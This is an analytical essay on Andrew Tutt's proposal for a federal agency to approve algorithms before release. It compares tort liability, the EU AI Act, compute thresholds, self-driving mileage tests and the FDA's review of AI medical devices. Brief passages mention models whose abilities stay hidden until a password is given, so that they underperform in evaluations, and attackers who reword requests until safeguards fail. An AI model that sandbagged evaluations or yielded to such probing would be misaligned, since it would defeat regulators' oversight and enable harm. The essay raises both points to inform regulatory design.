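# Andrew Tutt's "An FDA for Algorithms" and its proposal for premarket review

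## The article and the problem it addressed

*An FDA for Algorithms* is a 2017 article in the *Administrative Law Review* in which the American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a new federal agency to oversee algorithms. An algorithm is a set of instructions a computer can carry out, and Tutt was concerned with those that learn from data. The agency would sort algorithms by how hard they are to predict and explain, and by how much harm they could do. It would leave most alone and require some to meet standards or disclosure rules. The most complex and dangerous could not go on sale until the agency had accepted evidence that they were safe and effective for their intended use, and that their makers had guarded against harmful misuse.

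Tutt's proposal is modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose duties include deciding which new drugs companies may sell. A drug maker must put its product through several phases of testing and show the agency the results, and it cannot legally sell the drug until the agency approves it. This premarket approval is the strictest form of what lawyers call ex ante regulation, which controls products before they can do harm. Ex post regulation imposes penalties or compensation afterwards.

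Tutt (2016) posted the paper as a draft on SSRN, an online repository for scholarly work, in March 2016. A conference called "Unlocking the Black Box" took place at Yale Law School on April 2, according to *Accountable Algorithms*, a blog post by other contributors (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016). Tutt thanks the conference's participants in his author's note but doesn't say whether he presented there. By the time the article came out, in volume 69 of the journal, he was an attorney-adviser in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. He states in the note that the views are his own, so the article was not a government proposal.

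An abstract of *An FDA for Algorithms* on a Social Science Research Council site, apparently from the draft, would let the proposed agency keep "algorithms" off the market until trials have proved them safe and effective. The published abstract is narrower and would require approval only for "certain classes of new algorithms."

### Programmed and trained algorithms

Tutt's case for the agency starts from a change in how programmers work, which he explains with two chess programs. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, looked six to eight moves ahead in most positions and picked the move that led to the best board. It could not play every line out to checkmate, so it needed a way to score unfinished games. Its programmers gave it more than eight thousand "features," meaning facts about a position that might make it good or bad, and set most of these and their weights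 by hand. Tutt compares the result to a Swiss watch. It was intricate, but people had made every part and knew what each was for.

Giraffe, a chess program from 2015, learned to score positions by playing against itself, without its author specifying which facts about a position mattered. After 72 hours of training on a machine with two ten-core processors, its scoring method performed about as well as methods that experts had refined for decades.

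The ordinary spam filter falls between the two. In the simplest kind, a programmer picks the features, such as the words in the message or the names of attachments, and the program works out from labeled examples how much each should count. A more ambitious filter also finds the features itself from millions of raw emails, so it can learn that a deliberately misspelled "viagra" signals spam without being told. Tutt sees promise in this last step but also danger, because when the program finds its own features, its maker no longer has a list of reasons to consult if something goes wrong.

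Tutt distinguishes an algorithm's predictability, which is how easily someone can foresee its outputs, from its explainability, which is how easily someone can account for them afterward. An algorithm that is hard to predict or hard to explain is opaque. His best-known illustration is Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. A clue in the category "U.S. Cities" asked for the city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. The human players correctly answered Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto.

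Nobody had foreseen Watson's answer, "Toronto", which is a failure of predictability. IBM's engineers offered several explanations. Watson had learned to give category titles little weight, some American towns are called Toronto, and the Canadian Toronto has a team in baseball's American League. Watson may also have failed to link Chicago's airports to the war. The engineers could not say which of these had caused the error, or whether all had, and they had no ready way to teach Watson not to repeat it.

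In this example, the engineers could partly explain Watson's answer. They knew a good deal about how Watson treated categories and could see that its confidence in the answer was very low, but they couldn't point to a single cause, which is roughly what a court would want from them. An opaque program is also not necessarily dangerous. Tutt says that a program recommending films or soap does no great harm when it fails, however obscure its workings.

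### Why Tutt expected the courts to struggle

In the United States, people injured by a product normally turn to tort law, which is mostly state law and lets them sue whoever harmed them. Tutt gives three reasons to think that tort law will be poorly suited to learning algorithms.

One problem is that an algorithm's fault is hard to measure. Courts have a workable idea of what a careless person looks like, but not of what a careless algorithm looks like, since an algorithm may face situations no person has faced and do things no person would do. A self-driving car might cause a small collision on purpose to avoid a large one, and an investigator would have to decide whether that was an error or the system working as designed.

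The cause of a bad result is also hard to trace. When a trading program loses money on a stock, an outside observer can't tell from the loss alone whether the program read its data correctly and was unlucky or relied on a meaningless pattern.

Finally, it is hard to decide who should be liable when an algorithm causes harm, because each company involved can blame someone else. One company may write an algorithm and give the code away, and strangers may then adapt it to uses the company never imagined. Another may sell only training data. A third may sell a service in which a person has to confirm each decision the software proposes.

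Tutt illustrates the tracing problem most fully with hiring. Suppose a company trains an algorithm to pick out promising applicants, and it selects far more men than women. The cause may be a programmer's typing error, a bug in the training procedure, faulty training data, or discrimination in society at large that the algorithm has absorbed. Or there may be no discrimination at all, only an unlikely run of results that somebody happened to notice. The cause matters legally because a bug suggests that someone was careless, while a chance result suggests that nobody was. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection, and the evidence that would identify the cause lies in code and data that the company may hold as trade secrets.

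An applicant can sometimes detect a harm without knowing its cause. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal hiring guidelines, a selection test generally counts as having an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the most successful group's rate. If an algorithm picks 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's rate is 60 percent of the men's, which is below the threshold. Anyone with the totals can calculate this without knowing how the software works. In small samples, the gap may be due to chance, so 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women would be very weak evidence even though the ratio is the same. Tutt uses the four-fifths rule in one of his sample standards and addresses chance by requiring 95 percent statistical confidence. In his own example, then, detecting the harm is easier than deciding who is to blame for it and how to correct it.

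### Could liability adapt?

If all three difficulties are real, injured people will often lose their cases under the present rules. This alone does not show that an agency should approve algorithms in advance, because legislators could instead change what injured people have to prove.

They could, for instance, stop requiring proof of fault. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model state law that would apply this rule to catastrophic harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. The institute's companion draft would impose joint and several liability, which lets an injured person collect the whole sum from any one of the responsible companies and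 leaves those companies to settle their shares. The institute expects strict liability to push developers to make models safe before release, which is also the aim of premarket approval.

Tracing harm is a harder problem to solve, because even strict liability requires someone to connect the injury to the product. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) find that secrecy about safety measures and testing at AI laboratories makes it hard to establish liability after harm occurs. This supports part of Tutt's concern. But they propose systematic safety documentation, which a legislature could require without giving anyone the power to block releases.

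Tutt concedes that tort law handled the automobile "effectively, if imperfectly", which is probably the strongest precedent against him. He answers that generalist state judges adapt old principles to new technology slowly and unevenly. He dismisses a national liability system in a footnote, arguing that Congress does not usually legislate that way. That argument was reasonable in 2017 but is weaker now. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), which would set federal liability standards for AI products. Although the bill is far from becoming law, a national liability system deserves fuller discussion than Tutt gives it.

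Matthew Scherer, also a lawyer, proposed the most developed alternative of Tutt's time in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). Like Tutt, he wanted a specialist federal agency to test AI systems, and he doubted that juries choosing between hired experts could judge a technology's safety. But his agency could not ban any system. A company could submit its system for certification, along with the source code and test results, or sell it without certification.

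Someone hurt by a certified system would have to prove negligence in its design, manufacture or operation, while someone hurt by an uncertified system could recover full damages, without proving negligence, from any company that helped develop, distribute, sell or operate it. If every company behind a certified system had gone bankrupt, a public fund would make up the shortfall. Companies would thus have a strong reason to seek certification, and those that refused would bear the financial risk.

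Scherer's scheme provides expert review without a veto, so regulators could have the expertise Tutt calls for without the approval requirement he ties to it. One weakness, which Tutt's argument helps identify, is that the scheme restores the negligence standard for certified systems, and negligence is hard to prove when nobody can explain why a program did what it did. Courts would also have to hold hearings on whether the version that caused the harm had been modified since certification. MeriTalk later reported on a similar plan for optional safety certification, which developers could use to protect themselves in negligence suits, though the report does not trace the plan to Scherer.

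Liability works worst for harm so large that no defendant could pay for it, or so slow or rare that lawsuits come too late to change anyone's behavior. Tutt makes the second point, arguing that some algorithms may do damage over many years, or fail rarely but very badly, and that the market and the courts will react too slowly. Scherer concedes that FDA-style approval "might be necessary" if AI truly poses a catastrophic risk. Later writers on liability have had similar doubts about the courts. The Institute for Law & AI told US senators that existing law will work well in some respects but that courts "may be slow to respond," and AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that judges without technical expertise could steer AI development in ways nobody intended. An analysis in Lawfare gives tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role and says administrative regulation would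 probably be preferable if only one could be used.

Approval before release is only the most demanding form of administrative regulation. Tutt's argument for it is also awkward, because if it is "almost impossible to know in advance" when a learning algorithm will fail, as he writes, the regulator will have the same difficulty. A trial can measure how often a system fails under the trial's conditions, but it will usually miss the one-in-a-million disaster, which is among the harms he thinks courts are too slow to correct. The case for approval is therefore strongest for algorithms whose failures would be grave and that testing could plausibly reveal, and there are fewer of these than there are algorithms that courts will find difficult.

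### What Tutt built on

Each main part of Tutt's proposal had a precedent, which he cites. He calls his article indebted to Ryan Calo's 2014 white paper for the Brookings Institution, *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*. Calo opens with drivers who said their Toyotas had sped up on their own. The federal road safety agency could not tell whether software was responsible and had to ask NASA, whose engineers cleared the electronics in 2011. Calo complained that government kept handling such problems piecemeal, with little expertise and no way to pass on what it learned. He also worried about "emergent" behavior, meaning useful conduct that a system's operators cannot anticipate, and about a future of "victims without perpetrators."

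Tutt accepted that diagnosis but proposed a different remedy. The commission in the Brookings paper would at first only advise other parts of government, while his agency could forbid a sale. He also shifted the focus from robots to algorithms, reasoning that the change in how algorithms work creates the need for new regulation. This focus covers software such as hiring programs, which can do harm without a physical body.

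Tutt took the argument for a single regulator from Bar-Gill and Warren's *Making Credit Safer* (2008). They asked why the law protected Americans from exploding toasters but not from dangerous mortgages, and they blamed courts that stepped in too late and agencies that had either the power to act or the will, but not both. Tutt thought the regulation of algorithms would fail in the same way if responsibility for it stayed divided.

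Posner and Weyl's *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (2013) is the closest precedent for Tutt's proposal. They proposed that firms should need permission to sell new financial products from "a government agency designed along the lines of the FDA." The abstract of Tutt's published article repeats the words "agency designed along the lines of the FDA," and his title echoes theirs. He also adopted their account of when a product calls for a safety agency: when its failures take expertise to understand, feedback about defects comes late and unclear, and failure is very dangerous. His three grounds for a central regulator (complexity, opacity and dangerousness) follow that list closely.

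Posner and Weyl would have their agency ask mainly whether people would use a financial product more for insurance than for gambling, so it would at least ask the same question about every product. Tutt had no equivalent test. "Safe and effective" has to mean something different for a car, a trading program and a hiring tool, and he left it to the agency to work out what.

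## Classifying algorithms and approving them before release

A regulator that reviewed every algorithm would spend most of its time on software like spreadsheets and spell-checkers, so the agency would first have to classify algorithms. Tutt offers a five-type scale as one possibility, and he expects that a well-designed scale would exempt the vast majority of algorithms from federal scrutiny entirely.

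| Type | Nickname | What puts an algorithm there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White box | It is fully deterministic: it only carries out instructions fixed in advance |
| 1 | Grey box | It is not deterministic, but people can easily predict and explain how it varies |
| 2 | Black box | It has emergent properties that are hard or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | It can pass a Turing test, which Tutt equates with reaching or exceeding human intelligence |
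| 4 | Singularity | It can improve itself recursively, by producing better learning algorithms than itself |

The scale is easy to understand, and Otjacques (2017) reprinted it in *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* because, he said, it requires no deep knowledge of computer science. He also noted that machine-learning algorithms typically belong in Type 2, which is a problem if the scale is meant to distinguish between them. A program that recommends films and one that guides a surgical robot would both be Type 2.

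### Hard cases

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training. Those numbers usually stay fixed once training ends, so unless a programmer adds randomness, the network gives the same output for the same input every time, as Type 0 requires. But often nobody can explain why it gives that output, which is characteristic of Type 2. Giraffe, a chess program that taught itself to score positions, fits both descriptions.

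Hand-written programs can also be hard to classify. Deep Blue's programmers could trace why it had made a move, but they could not have predicted its moves unless they played chess as well as it did. Tutt distinguishes predictability from explainability elsewhere in the article, but his definition of Type 2 joins them with "or".

The flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX raises a different difficulty. It relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the aircraft's nose down when the reading indicated that the nose was too high. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, the reading was wrong, and the software pushed the nose down repeatedly until the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Engineers could explain afterward exactly what the software had done, so it was a white box, and a regulator who used the scale alone would have approved it.

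Language models are hard to classify at the upper end of Tutt's scale. In a Turing test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran one in 2025 with five-minute conversations. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, and 36 percent of the time when it was given minimal instructions. So whether the model counted as Type 3 depended on a paragraph of instructions, though it was presumably Type 2 throughout. Fooling a judge for five minutes also doesn't show that a system is sentient, or that it matches people at anything besides conversation.

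The scale handles these cases badly because it uses different criteria for different types. Types 0 and 1 differ in determinism, Type 2 is defined by opacity, and Types 3 and 4 are defined by capability. None of these criteria measures danger. Tutt also wants the agency to weigh potential harm, but he gives no scale for it, even though classification would have to depend mostly on harm.

### Sorting by use or by computing power

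The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies AI systems mainly by use. It lists certain purposes as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, school admissions, policing and border control. A hiring program is on the list no matter how easy it is to explain. The Act also covers AI safety components in certain products that already need outside checks, such as machinery. Companies must meet requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight before they sell a system for a listed purpose, although for most of these purposes they do the checking themselves. The Act does not cover all dangerous software, because its definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules people wrote.

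Classifying algorithms by a list of uses works badly for a model that can draft a letter, screen job applicants and write computer code. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, and it presumes that those trained with more than a set amount of computing power pose a "systemic risk".

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes adapting the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs. It relies on computing power from the start and would apply to any model whose developer plans to train it with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, which are elementary arithmetic steps. A regulator can apply this threshold before the model exists, which is an advantage over Tutt's scale because a planned model can't take a Turing test. Salvador wants approval before training as well as before release, since a thief could steal a finished model and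 a company could quietly use one in-house.

A fixed threshold goes out of date. Salvador cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take an eighth as many in two years and fall below the threshold. Chips also get cheaper. Salvador reports a projection that the cost of training a model with threshold-level capabilities would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. The regulator would want to lower the threshold to catch dangerous models, but also to raise it to keep the workload manageable. Salvador suggests tiers of scrutiny and a power to change the threshold, but still counts this among the problems that could make the scheme fail.

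Neither method is precise, but both are better than Tutt's scale for deciding what to regulate. Opacity is more useful for deciding what evidence to demand. Inspectors can read the code of a white-box algorithm and work out what it will do when a sensor fails, but they have to rely much more on trials for a black box.

### From advice to prohibition

After classifying algorithms, the agency Tutt proposes could regulate them lightly or strictly. Its lighter options would include publishing standards for design and liability. Design standards would set out how predictable and explainable a system should be. Tutt thinks programmers could often meet them, for example by finding the hidden features that make a black-box program effective and then building a more transparent program that performs as well. Liability standards would divide responsibility among the people who write, adapt, distribute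 and use an algorithm. Tutt leaves that division for the agency to work out with companies, open-source programmers, customers and potential victims.

Performance standards would set how well an algorithm must do its job. Tutt gives three samples, for self-driving cars, hiring programs and stock-trading programs. The trading standard is the weakest. It would require the maker to predict, with 95 percent confidence, how much the program's returns will swing, and to report that to investors. A very risky program would pass as long as its maker forecast the swings correctly. The standard also protects only investors. Salvador mentions a 2010 episode in which trading algorithms briefly erased about $1 trillion in stock market value, and a program could take part in a similar episode while meeting Tutt's standard.

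Tutt then sets out disclosure rules along three dimensions from Frank Pasquale's book *The Black Box Society* (2015). Disclosure can be cursory or thorough, go to a few outside experts or to the public, and come at once or after years. An agency can set each dimension separately. For instance, it might give auditors a hiring program's full code immediately and give applicants only a short description.

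In the lightest version of disclosure, an outside organization would certify an algorithm's code or training data, which would help keep both secret. In a middle version, the maker would describe in words how the algorithm works, how effective it is and which errors it is most likely to make, in a document similar to the filings companies make for investors. In the heaviest, the maker would have to reveal technical details, and federal law might override state protection for trade secrets. Tutt acknowledges in a footnote that Posner and Weyl, whose proposal for a financial products agency he drew on, called disclosure "notoriously weak".

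The agency's strictest powers would let it restrict how people use an algorithm, require approval before release, or both. Tutt's example is a self-driving algorithm for cruise control that the agency approves only for highways. Anyone who used it elsewhere, or who marketed an unapproved algorithm, could face legal sanctions.

Tutt takes the term "off-label use" from medicine, but his rule is stricter than the one for drugs. American doctors may generally prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose, and the law mainly restricts the manufacturer from promoting that use. Tutt would allow penalties for the use itself. He does not say whether the penalty would apply to a driver who uses highway cruise control in a town or to the company that failed to prevent it. The choice matters because a carmaker can program the system to work only on mapped highways, while the agency could hardly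 watch every driver.

Salvador's version puts the duty on the developer. An approved model would come with a "deployment card" stating the conditions under which the company may release it, and any other deployment would be illegal. The card could also require monitoring or emergency shutdown procedures. Secret use inside the company would be hard to detect, so Salvador wants legal protection for whistleblowers.

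Approval also depends on evidence that comes mostly from the applicant. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX, but according to Salvador, Boeing persuaded the agency to waive a requirement and covered up what it knew about unsafe systems. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. An AI developer could cheat in a similar way, because researchers have shown that a model's abilities can be hidden until it receives a password. Salvador proposes giving regulators full access to the model and letting them repeat a sample of the experiments without telling the company which ones.

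### What the driving standard would take

Tutt's most concrete requirement, for self-driving cars, is 95 percent confidence that the algorithm will be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. He bases the number on the national rate of traffic deaths in 2012 but applies it to accidents. Since some accidents kill several people, his limit is slightly looser than the average driver's record.

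The best possible test result is no fatal accidents. To calculate how many miles that result would require, suppose a car is just bad enough to fail, with a true rate of exactly 1.13 fatal accidents per hundred million miles. Over *m* hundred million miles, it will have 1.13 × *m* fatal accidents on average. If accidents are rare and independent of one another, the chance of having none is e^(−1.13*m*), where e is about 2.718. For 95 percent confidence, this chance must be no more than 5 percent, so that a failing car would rarely pass by luck. So 1.13 × *m* must be at least the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3.0. Dividing by 1.13 gives an *m* of about 2.65, so the car needs about 265 million miles.

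*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on engineering.com, cites a figure of 275 million miles from the RAND Corporation, a research organization. That figure is for a slightly lower rate of 1.09, and the formula above gives the same answer for that rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve years to cover 265 million miles.

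One fatal accident raises the requirement to about 420 million miles, and two raise it to about 560 million. Even a car twice as safe as the standard would usually have to drive farther, because it has only a 22 percent chance of covering 265 million miles without a fatal accident.

Proving that a car is better than human drivers by a stated margin can take far longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo ranging from 5 billion to 30 billion miles, and criticizes them for using a statistical method that is inaccurate when crashes are few. Kalra and Paddock of RAND concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test-driving alone could not show that a car was safe before its release.

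The driverless taxi company Waymo has now passed the 265 million mark, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in five metropolitan areas. It calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 percent. That implies about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

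This is strong evidence of safety, but it does not settle whether Waymo meets Tutt's standard. The figure combines deaths with serious injuries, and if even one of the three crashes was fatal, the required distance would rise to 420 million miles. Tutt counts any fatal accident in which the algorithm is "involved", regardless of fault, so a fatal crash would count even if a speeding driver hit a driverless car waiting at a red light.

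A fleet could miss Tutt's companion limit, fewer than 80 injuries per 100 million miles, and still be much safer than the drivers around it. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles equals 67 per 100 million, so it would fail if those crashes hurt more than about 1.2 people each on average. Waymo estimates that human drivers on comparable streets have 377 injury crashes per 100 million miles, after adjusting for unreported crashes. The two standards differ because Tutt's number comes from the whole country, including freeways and empty rural roads, while Waymo's comparison is with city streets. An agency would need a different standard for each kind of road, and Tutt expected it to supply that sort of detail.

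Waymo covered these miles after it had put its cars on the road, and it describes the data as "retrospective validation". An agency that demanded 265 million miles before release would never have received them. Under Tutt's conditional approval, the agency could allow a small fleet in one city and widen the permission as the evidence came in. But the first permission would have to rest on evidence such as simulation, track tests and engineering review, and the public would be taking part in the rest of the trial.

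### When the software changes

The calculation assumes that the car stays the same for all 265 million miles, but self-driving software changes over time, as Waymo's did during the several years its total covers. In July 2026, Waymo said it had begun testing its sixth-generation system on a new vehicle, a Hyundai, with a specialist on board.

If every update reset the mileage count to zero, no company could meet the standard. One that updated its software monthly would have to drive about as many miles each month as Waymo has driven in total. But a company could earn approval with one program and then run another if updates never reset the count. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, a researcher points out that all the evidence is certain to be relevant only if nothing changes. He prefers to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers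 already had from their other precautions. Under that approach, miles driven before an update would still count, but how much would depend on what had changed. A new map of one neighborhood would leave most of their value intact, while a new method of detecting pedestrians might not.

However, someone has to judge which changes are large, and in a learned system a small change to the code or training data can have wide effects. The FDA faces this question with medical software. For frontier models, Salvador proposes requiring a developer who retrains a model during review to repeat a large, representative sample of the tests. This is practical for tests that take hours on a computer, but not for road tests that take twelve years.

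### A standard for a general-purpose model

Tutt's method suits driving unusually well because everyone agrees that a fatal crash is a failure, miles measure how much a car has been used, and human drivers provide a benchmark. A general-purpose language model has none of these. Its failures range from giving a wrong date to helping with a biological weapon, and it has no obvious unit of use, since a conversation might be a request for a recipe or a week of unsupervised programming.

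An agency could still use the arithmetic for narrow questions. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than one in 10,000 health conversations, a developer would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure. The conversations would have to be a fair sample of what patients ask, and doctors would have to check the answers. The agency could use doctors' own error rate as the benchmark. But this standard would cover only one use, and the agency would need many more like it, so it would again need a list of uses like the European one.

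Calculations based on failure rates don't work for deliberate misuse. They assume that failures happen at random, but someone who wants a model's help with a weapon will keep rewording the request until something works. Even a failure rate of one in a million offers little protection if an attacker can find the request that succeeds. For this kind of risk, a regulator would do better to measure the most harm the model can do and how long its safeguards hold up against skilled people trying to break them.

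Large-scale harms that have never happened are even harder to assess. FAA rules cap the expected number of casualties for commercial space launches at 0.0001, but Salvador finds no reliable way to put a probability on most AI risks. Salvador instead proposes that the regulator and the developer agree on a list of specific requirements for each model and each setting where people will use it. The developer would then have to show by experiment that the model meets every requirement. Aircraft rules take this approach, but they draw on decades of crashes. Salvador doubts that anyone can yet write a complete list for AI, and considers this perhaps the most threatening problem for approval before release.

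## The comparison with drugs and the case for one federal agency

Drug regulators, like anyone regulating algorithms, lack a complete list of what can go wrong, so they require manufacturers to test drugs on volunteers and record what happens. Tutt thinks the same method would suit opaque algorithms, and he defends it by comparing them with drugs and recounting the FDA's history. He argues separately that one federal agency should regulate algorithms. Either argument could succeed without the other, since fifty states could each require trials, and a single agency could limit itself to advice.

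### Working without an explanation

Doctors prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, and Tutt expects the same to become true of the most important algorithms. Kim (2026) adds in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that a chemist can describe a molecule exactly without being able to trace everything it does in the body, just as an engineer can describe a neural network's structure without knowing what its trained parameters do in combination. In both cases, the practical way to learn whether the product works is to try it.

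Algorithms are easier to test than drugs. An examiner can run a program on the same stored X-rays repeatedly, and Kim notes that many programs can share one set of patient records, so most tests would need no new volunteers. He would still require some use by practicing doctors before approval.

But results carry over less well between algorithms than between drugs. A generic manufacturer need not repeat the original trials because pills with the same active ingredient in the same dose should have the same effect, whereas two networks with the same design may behave differently. Kim cites an experiment in which researchers repeatedly retrained BERT, an early language model, changing only the random starting numbers in its final layer, and found that accuracy varied by tens of percentage points.

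### Side effects

The next premise is that the harms of both drugs and algorithms are hard to foresee. Kim cites a review of 86 AI systems for reading medical images, in which 70 were less accurate on outside data than on their developers' data, a few of them by more than 20 percent. The developers' tests had overstated the systems' accuracy, which is a good reason for a regulator to ask for better tests.

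However, a drug acts on the body, and bodies are similar enough that a trial in Ohio is a fair guide to results in Oregon. An algorithm's failures depend more on its surroundings, including what people do with its output. Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, one of Kim's examples, is authorized only to alert a doctor to scans that may show a stroke. If the alerts are usually right, doctors may start to treat them as diagnoses, and a test of the software alone would not reveal that. Drug trials at least establish a safe dose, which gives patients some protection when doctors prescribe a drug for another purpose, but software has no equivalent of a safe dose.

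The comparison with drugs is weaker still for some of the nonmedical algorithms Tutt had in mind. A drug trial compares people who took the drug with people who did not. A trading program that helps start a crash hurts investors who never used it, so there is no untreated group.

### What the FDA's history proves

Tutt expects readers to object that algorithms are too new to regulate, that they don't need regulation, or that regulating them does more harm than good. He answers each objection briefly but prefers to rely on "a page of history."

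The Food and Drug Act of 1906 set rules for purity and labeling but let companies sell most drugs without testing them. In 1937 a Tennessee manufacturer dissolved sulfanilamide, an effective antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison commonly used as antifreeze. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and more than a hundred people died. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which gave the FDA power to review new drugs before sale.

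That law said little about what evidence a company needed, and it let doctors try new drugs on any number of patients as long as they called it an experiment. When an American company applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative, it had already distributed tens of thousands of doses in this way. The FDA held up the application for a year because the company's claims did not match even its cursory animal tests. During that year, evidence emerged that the drug caused severe birth defects. Thousands of children around the world were born with them, but only a handful in the United States. In 1962 Congress required controlled trials of safety and effectiveness, with safeguards for the people taking part.

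Tutt sees a stable pattern here, in which a crisis leads the public to demand more regulation, and he would rather create the agency before the crisis. The pattern suggests that the public will demand regulation, but not that the regulation will be good, since frightened voters can just as easily demand a bad law. Tutt therefore also needs evidence that reviewing drugs before they are sold did more good than harm.

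The two disasters provide some evidence for premarket review. An animal test would probably have exposed the poison in 1937, and American families largely escaped thalidomide because the FDA could withhold permission to sell it. But thalidomide is an awkward argument for the 1962 law, because the FDA stopped it under the 1938 law. The new requirement to prove that a drug works would have made little difference, since thalidomide did work as a sedative. The new rules on experiments addressed the problem more directly, because the American victims had received the drug through a gap in the earlier rules.

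Disasters are also a biased sample. The victims of a bad drug are easy to identify, but nobody can say for certain who died because a good drug was still under review. The FDA now accepts part of this objection. According to Kim, its device center counts a patient's inability to get a potentially life-saving treatment as a safety concern. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a letter from the business lobby, warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful AI tools.

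The harm from a delay depends on the product. Delaying a program that detects strokes by a year could lead to deaths, but delaying one that ranks job applicants does much less harm, because employers can go on reading résumés. Tutt's agency could consider this difference when deciding which algorithms need approval.

Tutt tells those who think it is too early to regulate that algorithms improve so fast that "too soon" will turn into "too late" almost at once. He may be right, but a regulator that acts early knows less about what it needs to prevent. When Congress strengthened drug regulation in 1938 and 1962, it knew exactly what had gone wrong and could write rules against it.

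### How the FDA reviews medical algorithms

The FDA has been authorizing medical devices that use AI since 1995, so its record is a partial test of Tutt's idea. It reviews them under its rules for devices, which are much looser than its rules for drugs. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorizations through June 2026, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The annual number rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Companies used three routes:

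| Route | What the company must show | AI authorizations |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo | The device is new in kind, and its risk is low or moderate | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | A high-risk device is safe and effective | 21 (1.3%) |

Only premarket approval closely resembles the review of a new drug, and very few AI devices go through it. A device cleared through 510(k) can serve as the comparison for the next one. Kim traces one such chain from WRDensity, an AI program that assesses breast density in medical images, through older products without AI to 1991, as far back as the FDA's records go. The agency sorts devices mainly by purpose, so a deep-learning program that outlines organs in a scan can share a category and a risk level with one that adjusts brightness and contrast.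 Even a new kind of device faces the harder De Novo review only once. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo grants created categories in which companies later obtained 181 clearances through 510(k).

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists performance testing among the things the FDA compares in a 510(k) review, so Kim goes too far in writing that 510(k) has no testing requirements. The route does not generally require a trial on patients, though, and few companies run one. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that only 34 of the 1,357 devices had registered trials. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, a review of 717 devices, found that 5 percent had undergone prospective testing, which follows new cases instead of looking back at old records,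 and only 8 percent had been tested with a human user.

These figures are less alarming for some devices than for others. About a quarter of the authorizations are for scanners and other imaging machines that include some AI, and engineers don't need to follow patients for years to check whether a picture has become sharper. A program that looks for strokes needs better evidence than a check of image sharpness.

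Recalls suggest that the missing evidence matters. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 devices, typically a little over a year after authorization. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also studied 903 devices and found recalls more likely where information from clinical studies was missing. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because careful companies both run more studies and build better products. The same study found that problems with how people used the devices triggered recalls most often, and a test without users would tend to miss such problems.

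Calling an agency "an FDA for algorithms" wouldn't guarantee the kind of review Tutt describes. Faced with hundreds of applications a year, the real FDA clears nearly all AI devices by comparing them with older products. An agency responsible for algorithms in every industry would receive far more applications and would be under great pressure to find a similar shortcut.

### Products that change after approval

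A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but developers keep changing their software. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson raise this objection in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023). They write that companies update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many formal audits would be obsolete before anyone finished them.

The FDA's answer is the "predetermined change control plan," which Congress authorized in 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service, a company normally needs a new submission to make a significant change to a device. In a plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make and how it will assess them, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the original device. For example, a company might propose to retrain a lung-scan program every year and release the new version only if it reaches a stated accuracy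 on a specified set of scans. It could then release each version that met the standard without a new submission.

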